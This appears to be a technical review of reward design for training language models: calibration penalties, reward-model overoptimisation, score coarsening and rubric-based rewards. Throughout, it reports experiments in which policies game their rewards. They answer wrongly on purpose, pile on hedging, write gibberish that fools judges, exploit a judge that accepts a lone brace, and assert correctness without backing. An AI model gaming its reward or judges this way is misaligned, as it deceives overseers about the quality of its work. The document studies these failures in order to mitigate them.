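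Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. To calculate their main measure, expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The "other tasks" are six sets of questions that the model was not trained on.

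| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and Brier, no written analysis at use | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
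| Correctness only, with written analysis at use | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks, the error halved, but confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points on average. After separate training on mathematics, the error there fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

The last two rows show that the reward reduced error much more than reasoning in words about uncertainty did. Asking an ordinarily trained model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

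A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time would have no calibration error if it stated 62% confidence in every answer. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The model with the Brier term scored 69% on HotpotQA, so its confidence was informative but far from reliable for spotting errors.

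### How much should confidence count?

The reward should balance correctness and calibration, because a model trained only on the Brier penalty could earn a perfect score by always giving wrong answers with zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

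If the penalty has weight $k$, a model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 2$ this equals $p(2p - 1)$, which is negative whenever the chance of being right is below one half. On such questions the model earns more reward by deliberately answering wrongly and saying so. Tan and colleagues saw roughly this pattern on the modified HotpotQA questions. Accuracy was 21.0% on hard questions and 62.7% on easy ones when only correctness was rewarded, 20.3% and 63.2% with the standard penalty, and 9.6% and 53.0% with the doubled penalty. The doubled penalty did little harm on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another, so the theory shows the risk but doesn't predict when a model will learn the exploit.

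Even the standard weight can reduce accuracy in practice. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict during training. When an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its correct answers, reinforcing those answers raises its average confidence, which makes calibration worse. Accuracy and calibration then pull the same parameters in opposite directions, even though the best possible policy satisfies both.

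Their solution is to train the answer and the confidence on separate rewards, each affecting only its own part of the text. The target for confidence takes into account the share of correct answers in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, that share is 0.25, a steadier target than a single 0 or 1. In mathematics, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Accuracy was similar to GRPO's and 4.3% higher than with the reward of Damani and colleagues.

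In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) instead ask the model for two confidence scores, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. They also penalize the model for differences between the two scores when the answer is correct, and for confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. The table gives accuracy in mathematics, which the models were trained on, and calibration error on other kinds of questions.

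| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier | Accuracy, RL-ARC | Error, correctness only | Error, with Brier | Error, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The Brier term cost the Llama model more than seven points of accuracy, and RL-ARC recovered over half of them. But some of RL-ARC's better calibration may come from a bias towards caution. With both extra penalties at weight 1, the reward is highest when the stated confidence is

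$$q = \frac{p}{1 + p(1-p)}$$

which is always below $p$ unless the model is certain to be right or wrong. For an answer with an even chance, the best confidence to state is 0.4. This bias would help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, and hurt a model that was already cautious.

### Low, medium and high

These experiments used numerical confidence, but the same reward works for words if the developer fixes a value for each one. Suppose "low", "medium" and "high" stand for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The Brier-based reward then becomes:

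| Word | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.19 | −0.01 | Below 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.75 | −0.25 | Between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| High | 0.99 | −0.81 | Above 0.7 |

Using a word with value $q$ instead of the exact probability $p$ adds $(q-p)^2$ to the expected squared error. With the three words, the nearest value is never more than 0.2 away, so the best word adds at most 0.04. If all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, it adds 0.011 on average. The Brier term in the HotpotQA experiment reduced the average squared error from 0.37 to 0.21, a reduction four times as large as the most that the three words could add.

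Misunderstandings can add much more error than rounding. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right and a reader takes "high" to mean 60%, the added error is 0.09. When readers' interpretations average out to the intended value but have a standard deviation of $s$, they add $s^2$ to the error on average. A standard deviation of 0.2 therefore adds as much error as rounding does in the worst case, and one of about 0.11 adds as much as rounding does on average. At the extreme, an airman who read "probably" as 20% when the writer meant 70% would add 0.25.

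A program that looks up each word's value doesn't have this problem, and models seem to learn either format about equally well. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares OLMo 2 models trained to express uncertainty in words or in numbers. On three sets of factual questions, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with words and 0.78 to 0.81 with numbers for how faithfully their output reflected their own confidence. Numbers may have scored slightly higher because the words had to be converted to numbers for scoring.

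A developer can also use a model's record of right and wrong answers to work out what probability each of its expressions should stand for. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human interpretations of 115 expressions and used them to predict which of a model's answers were right. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. They then learned a new value for each expression from the model's correct and incorrect answers. If each answer contains only one expression, and we ignore the adjustment they made for rare expressions, the best value is the share of answers with that expression that were right. When 95% of the answers a model marks "likely" are correct, "likely" should count as 0.95 for that model, whatever people mean by it.

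A user reading the answer would still take "likely" in the ordinary sense, so the number has to appear in the text. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writer meant. Their answers overlapped with the official range by an average of 32% when they saw only the words and 66% when the range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up made little difference compared with the words alone.

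## Does coarsening a score make it harder to exploit?

Coarsening a score can make it harder to exploit, as long as the differences it removes don't reflect quality. In the main experiments, published in June 2026, sorting a reward model's scores into groups reduced reward hacking in an 8-billion-parameter policy. But capping the scores gives some of the same benefit without coarsening them, and neither change helps much once the policy finds bad answers that the judge puts in the top group.

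### How optimisation uses up a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard measurement of the problem. Collecting human judgments throughout training was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for up to 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score and tracked the large model's "gold" score as well. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, which is known as over-optimisation.

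The gold score followed simple curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, and for reinforcement learning, the gains were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first and $\beta$ how quickly exploitation reduces the gain, and both values differ by method. With best-of-$n$ sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so exploitation can occur without an explicit score.

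More preference data improves a policy only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. When $K$ is not the limiting term, 300,000 comparisons allow only about 25% more improvement than 3,000. In their theoretical model, an upper bound of this form applies to every method of turning comparisons into a policy, so coarsening a score cannot raise the bound, though it may help a policy get closer to it.

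Random errors in the learned score would not explain why quality falls. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average. Selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that inflate the score, but quality still improves. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for instance by following a pattern that the policy can learn.

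### Small differences become a target

Oversensitivity can create such a pattern. *Discretizing Reward Models* illustrates this with six right answers and two wrong ones to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −8.2 to Hsieh Su-wei, who won the women's doubles. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, slightly lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

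Two measures separate the errors. Let $u$ be an answer's true quality, $r$ its score and $\epsilon$ a tolerance, the largest gap in scores that counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is how often a better answer scores clearly higher than a worse one, and specificity is how often equally good answers tie:

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

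Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25% on the Wimbledon question. ArmoRM, another popular reward model, had a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of 18.7% with a tolerance suited to its smaller scale. Benchmarks mostly don't measure oversensitivity because they are built on the assumption that one answer is always better. The top models agree with annotators 94% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

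Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, even a tiny difference can have a large effect on training. Suppose eight answers to a prompt are all correct, and the reward model gives 0.81 to the four that hedge and 0.80 to the four that don't. The advantages are 1 for the hedged answers and −1 for the others. They would be the same if four answers were right and got a reward of 1, and four were wrong and got 0. As the policy improves, more groups consist entirely of correct answers, so more of its training may reinforce hedging. If all eight answers got the same reward, the prompt would not push the policy towards or away from hedging.

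### A perfect ranking can still be oversensitive

A reward model can correctly rank every pair of answers that differ in quality and still give different scores to equally good answers. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and each step adds $s$ to the score. The reward model's error is equally likely to take any value between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The errors are too small to lift a worse answer above a better one, but two equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score.

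Allowing a tolerance helps only up to a point. With $\epsilon$ measured in units of $s$, the results for neighbouring quality classes are

$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$$

When the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0, discriminative ability is 1 and specificity is 0. Raising the tolerance improves specificity, but some real differences then count as ties. The average of the two measures is $\frac{1}{2} + \epsilon - \frac{3}{4}\epsilon^2$, which is highest at $\epsilon = 2/3$. At that point, discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and their average is 5/6.

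A threshold can do better. If there are two quality classes and the threshold lies halfway between their average scores, every good answer scores above it and every bad one below. Replacing the scores with 1 and 0 then removes the part of the score unrelated to quality, so discriminative ability and specificity are both perfect and their average is 1.

### Grouping scores by dropout

In practice the quality classes are unknown, so the algorithm in *Discretizing Reward Models* estimates them from the reward model's uncertainty. It scores each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network each time (dropout), and measures how much the scores vary. It then treats each score as normally distributed and calculates the probability that two answers' scores lie within a chosen distance $\Delta$ of each other. It groups answers so that this probability exceeds a set minimum for every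 pair in a group, and gives the groups whole-number rewards in order of their average score.

For Skywork V1, $\Delta$ was 10 and the minimum probability was 0.8. If each Wimbledon score has a standard deviation of 2, the 6.9-point gap between Djokovic and Hsieh gives a probability of 0.86, so they can share a group. Juan Sebastián Cabal, Farah's partner in the men's doubles, scored −15.4, which is 14.1 points below Djokovic and only 3.4 above Jack Sock. The gap to Djokovic gives a probability of 0.07, so Cabal would be grouped with the wrong answers. Grouping removes the spurious difference between Djokovic and Hsieh but cannot correct a large error like the one in Cabal's score.

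The researchers chose $\Delta$ and the minimum probability using 13 handwritten prompts. Increasing the number of dropout runs from 3 to 12 made almost no difference, which suggests that the hand-picked distance may account for most of the method's effect. This is plausible because dropout measures how much a score varies, and a reward model that consistently gives hedged answers higher scores can do so without its scores varying at all. The method made training about 15% slower.

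### Three experiments

The researchers first tested the groups without training a policy, using the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark that includes prompts with several right answers. The last two columns show how often every right answer outranked every wrong one. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, raw | Specificity, grouped | All right above all wrong, raw | All right above all wrong, grouped |
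|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 68.6 | 36.3 |

Grouping raised the average of discriminative ability and specificity for all four models. It also greatly reduced the number of prompts on which every right answer scored above every wrong one, because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as a failure on that measure. These measures alone can't show whether the gain outweighs the loss, because that depends on how training handles ties. Coarsening by itself did not help, since splitting the scores at their median lowered the average for every model, for example from 70.8 to 64.0 for Skywork V1.

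The second experiment used reward models with a known flaw. For one of these models, 80% of the training comparisons favoured an answer that followed the instructions over one that did not, and 20% favoured hedged wording over confident wording in equally correct answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against this reward model three times in each condition. With raw scores, the policy followed instructions better at first and then worse, while using more and more hedging words. Its reply to a riddle about a casino became cluttered with "possibly". With grouped scores, the policy had settled on a sensible answer to the riddle by step 64 and still gave it at step 112.

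When only 10% of the comparisons were about hedging, training on raw scores still reduced correctness somewhat. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well in that case but very badly in the 80–20 case. The experiment's design suits the grouping method, because the comparisons rewarded hedging only when the two answers were equally good, as the theory assumes.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained the same policy with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, using the four real reward models and two KL penalties, with three runs per condition. They compared raw and grouped rewards on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Grouped rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers counted the other 14 as no different. With only three runs per condition, an improvement of that size would occur by chance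 perhaps one time in seven. Ten is more than chance would predict, but the comparisons are not all independent, because the three tests share the same trained models.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, the competition problems, where the untrained model scored 47.2%.

| Reward model | Raw, KL weight 0.01 | Grouped, KL weight 0.01 | Raw, KL weight 0.05 | Grouped, KL weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
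| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Grouping scores helped most with ArmoRM, but the policy still ended up worse than before training. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, grouped rewards averaged 18 points less than raw ones. The researchers did not count this as a loss because one of the three runs had collapsed, which made the standard deviation very large. In that collapse, the policy answered example problems instead of the real one, a failure that also occurred with raw rewards. "Never significantly worse" is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, and it covers only one policy and one algorithm.

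### What the proof takes for granted

The proof above requires errors smaller than half the gap between quality classes. The paper's appendix instead assumes normally distributed errors, which can be any size, and shows that a midpoint threshold still gives a higher average than raw scores at any tolerance smaller than the gap. The advantage is smaller, though. Suppose the gap is twice the standard deviation of the errors. At best, raw scores average 0.68, and the threshold averages 0.72. When the gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, the advantage can shrink to about 0.01.

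In the first of these cases, the threshold also reduces the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, from 92% to 71%. Most of the lost pairs become ties. The share in which the worse answer scores higher falls from 7.9% to 2.5%. The policy therefore gets fewer useful comparisons but also far fewer misleading ones.

The threshold has to be in the right place as well. If it lies a distance $t$ from the centre of a quality class, measured in gaps between classes, it separates two equally good answers from that class with probability

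$$\max\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2} - 2t^2\right)$$

This never happens at the edge of the class, where $t = 1/2$, but it happens half the time at the centre. The two answers then differ by a full reward of 1, so the average spurious difference at the centre is half a step, compared with a third of a step for the raw scores. A badly placed threshold can make the original problem worse, which may be why splitting at the median did so poorly.

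Quality may vary continuously rather than fall into classes. *Discretizing Reward Models* argues that people can perceive only a limited number of differences between answers. That is convincing for naming a tennis champion but less so for an essay, which a writer can keep improving in small ways. If quality is continuous, any threshold separates some answers that are almost equally good and gives the same score to others that differ more. For example, among the models that learned to draw boxes around objects, those trained with pass-or-fail rewards fell behind under strict standards.

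Optimisation can also undermine the assumption about errors. A reward model's errors may be small on the answers a policy usually writes, but training changes what the policy writes. For example, adding one "possibly" might raise a score by less than a correct answer does, but adding twenty might raise it by more.

### Coarse or merely capped?

Sorting scores into groups changes two things, because it makes them coarser and also stops a few extreme scores from dominating. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, kept the rewards continuous and limited only their range. Their method, preference as reward, subtracts the score of a reference answer written by the model before training and applies the sigmoid function:

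$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the reward model prefers the new answer. Raising a score from the reference level to one point above it increases the reward by 0.23, but raising it from four points above to five adds only 0.011. The policy therefore gains much less from raising scores that are already very high, which are also the least trustworthy. Once the predicted preference passed about 0.8, it no longer matched the win rates another judge assigned.

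The table shows results for Gemma2-2B after one pass through the training data with PPO. The length-adjusted win rate is measured against the model before reinforcement learning, so 50% means no change.

| Reward | Range | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Unlimited | 0.1% |
| Divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the running mean | Unlimited | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | Limited, but moves with the mean | 0% |
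| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Limited above only | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Preference as reward | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

The two continuous rewards with a fixed range did best, so coarseness isn't necessary for resisting this kind of hacking. The clipped reward also had a limit, but it probably failed because that limit rose with the policy's average score, so the policy could always gain more. In a longer run, simple rescaling also began to fail, but preference as reward did not.

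Much of this benefit may depend on PPO. Preference as reward helped less under GRPO, which the grouping experiments used. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell during training from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and to about 0.62 with shaped scores. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's value model, a separate network that predicts rewards and becomes unstable when they are large. GRPO's normalisation could be another reason, since it enlarges the small differences that remain between high scores. Coarsening can turn those differences into ties, which normalisation does not enlarge, so under GRPO it could help in a way that a cap cannot.

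*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) reports the most direct comparison, from training a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot to be empathetic. A scalar reward model, WorldPM-72B, estimated the probability that each reply was better than a reference reply. One run used this probability as the reward, and another used 1 if the reply was more likely than not to be better and 0 otherwise. In both runs the chatbot learned to exploit the reward by writing ever longer replies, but this began later with the binary reward. Since both rewards lay between 0 and 1, the delay suggests that coarsening made the reward harder to exploit. However, the evidence is limited to training curves for one reward model, and the paper neither quantifies the delay nor shows that a binary reward prevents hacking.

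The same project shows that a reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it resists hacking. WorldPM chose the better reply in 98.0% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for a judge that wrote out its reasoning, yet training was stable only with the judge. The two rewards differed in more than coarseness, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

### Removing the irrelevant features instead

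Another approach is to keep a continuous score but stop the reward model from using features that have nothing to do with preference. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, did this with an information bottleneck. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short internal summary $S$ and then computes the score from the summary alone. Training maximises

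$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the pair of answers and $Y$ the human preference between them. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the preference. The second penalises any information about the answers beyond what the preference explains.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, GPT-4 preferred answers from the policy trained with InfoRM in 71.1% of comparisons on requests for help, and answers from the one trained with a standard reward model in 13.4%. InfoRM's advantage was less clear when the standard model had a KL penalty. On prompts testing harmlessness, InfoRM then won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. Miao and colleagues noticed that the summaries of hacked answers were far from the summaries of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. Penalising that distance raised InfoRM's wins in the same comparison to 33.9% and reduced its losses to 27.1%.

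A threshold discards small differences whatever caused them, while a bottleneck discards features that do not help to predict preferences. The bottleneck may therefore keep a feature such as length or hedging if the people who supplied the preferences tended to favour it. In the 80–20 experiment, hedging predicted a fifth of the preferences, so a bottleneck might well have kept it. The two methods could work together, but the grouping experiments compared grouping only with clipping, averaging several scores and splitting at the median.

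### Wrong answers in the top group

Coarsening limits what a policy can gain from an overrated answer. Suppose that before training, 40% of a policy's answers are right and score 1.0, 0.1% are wrong answers that the reward model overrates at 1.2, and the rest score 0. With a KL weight of 0.02, the optimal policy for the raw scores multiplies the ratio of overrated to right answers by $\exp(0.2/0.02)$, or about 22,000, so 98% of its answers are overrated. If scores above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, right and overrated answers get the same reward and keep their original proportions, so only about 0.25% of the optimal policy's answers are overrated.

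The protection depends on right answers being common. On a hard task, where right and overrated answers each make up 1% of the samples, the same threshold leads to a policy that is wrong half the time. The reward is then at its maximum, so it can't drive further improvement. A raw score could still correct the policy if it rated the right answers higher, but coarsening removes that difference. Real training can do worse than this calculation, because a trick that works on every prompt is easier to learn than many different right answers.

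Zhang and colleagues encountered such a failure with the coarsest possible reward, which was 1 if a language model judged that a human had written the reply and 0 if not. The reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange text that the judge mistook for human writing. On a test the researchers built from these replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 12.5% correctly, GPT-5 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3%. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a related problem, in which judges grading against a list of criteria often gave full credit to every answer to a prompt, including some that merely claimed to meet the criteria.

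Training a special judge for human-like text did not immediately solve the problem. A version that saw only the reply classified 90.6% of the collected examples correctly, but during training the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. A version that also read the conversation classified only 31.3% of the same examples correctly, yet it was the only one Zhang and colleagues found usable. Both versions gave a binary reward, so the difference came from the information available to the judge.

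## Can a model exploit verbal judgments too?

Models can also exploit verbal judgments, and in several 2026 experiments they learned to do so within a few hundred training steps. In most of these experiments, the judge gave its evaluation in words but the policy received a number. More limited evidence suggests that models can also exploit critiques that the policy reads directly.

The main method of this kind is rubric-based training. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a particular prompt, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". A judge, usually a language model, reads an answer and says yes or no to each criterion. If $s_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, the usual reward is

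$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and an algorithm such as GRPO maximises it. (Some rubrics also take off points for faults.) Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count interpretability among the method's attractions, because a developer can look up which criteria an answer met. The policy receives only $R$.

Scoring an answer by adding up a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on a list of criteria can fail in three ways. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, the list may omit something important, or the answer may earn enough easy points to offset a serious fault.

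### Fooling the judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separated the judge's errors from the rubric's. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same criteria. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

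| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medicine / science | False credit, medicine | False credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the new credit was false. The medical policy trained with this judge was tested on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Each setting had only one training run.

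The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that was not in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

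Changing the criteria during training helps somewhat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left a random 30% or 50% of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that no single criterion was a constant target. A stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and still fell 16.4 points when training left out half the criteria.

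A more accurate judge is usually better, but average accuracy can mislead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, reports that judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it, though it calls this only a coarse guide. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that check a mathematical answer against the correct one. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

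A policy can exploit such a flaw only if it sometimes writes the answer that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the policy produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest product. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. The researchers had planted the tricks in the policy beforehand, and without planting they saw no exploitation in 300 steps.

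### Asking whether the answer is correct

A judge can also answer a single general question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics by asking a judge, after each solution, "Is the answer correct?" The judge was the model itself, and it did not see the correct answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would say yes.

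Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely following that of a model trained on the correct answers. But when training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and empty assurances that the result had to be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

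Accuracy stayed stable when the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and it declined only slightly with 1%. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. If a judge with the correct answer gives a wrong solution a 0.01% chance of a yes, the reward is −9.2. A penalty of that size on 1% of the problems lowers the average reward by 0.092, which nearly cancels the benefit of raising the chance of a yes from 90% to 99% on all the others.

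Repeatedly conditioning on the judge's "yes" would not avoid this problem, because it approaches the same policy as maximising this reward.

### What the criteria leave out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

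The rubrics help explain the difference. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the total weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would solve the problem. It is also probably impossible to list every way an answer might be misleading or bloated.

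A developer who knows what is missing can ask about it. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave models the correct answer with each training problem, then a random answer at test time. Models trained on correctness tended to justify whatever answer they were given. A model trained on whether the solution followed logically from the question ignored the false answer and got over 80% right.

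### Making up for a critical failure

Suppose a user reports severe chest pain. The rubric gives two points for telling them to call an ambulance and one point each for advising rest, listing possible causes and suggesting a better diet. The table compares four ways of combining the verdicts on these criteria. The grouped version pairs the ambulance criterion with rest, and causes with diet, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets both criteria. In the last column, an answer earns no points unless it mentions the ambulance.

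| The answer includes | Weighted sum | All four required | Two groups | Ambulance required first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, causes and diet | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ambulance only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ambulance and rest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sum, three minor passes outweigh the critical failure. Requiring all four criteria removes that advantage but gives every incomplete answer the same reward, so the policy can't learn from comparing them. Grouping keeps some of the differences, but the first answer still scores higher than the second because the groups' points are added. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) recommends dependencies like the one in the last column, in which a criterion earns no credit when its prerequisite fails.

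*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used clinical questions to test the effect of aggregation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, three times for each kind of reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, then scored the answers for rubric coverage and appropriateness. It judged coverage by HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, and appropriateness by criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

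| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold jointly | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

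Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28.1. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

Grouping changes which criteria are worth learning. Under a sum, making a criterion more likely to hold always pays at the same rate. In a group $k$ with total weight $W_k$, it pays in proportion to the chance that the group's other criteria hold:

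$$\frac{\partial\, E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

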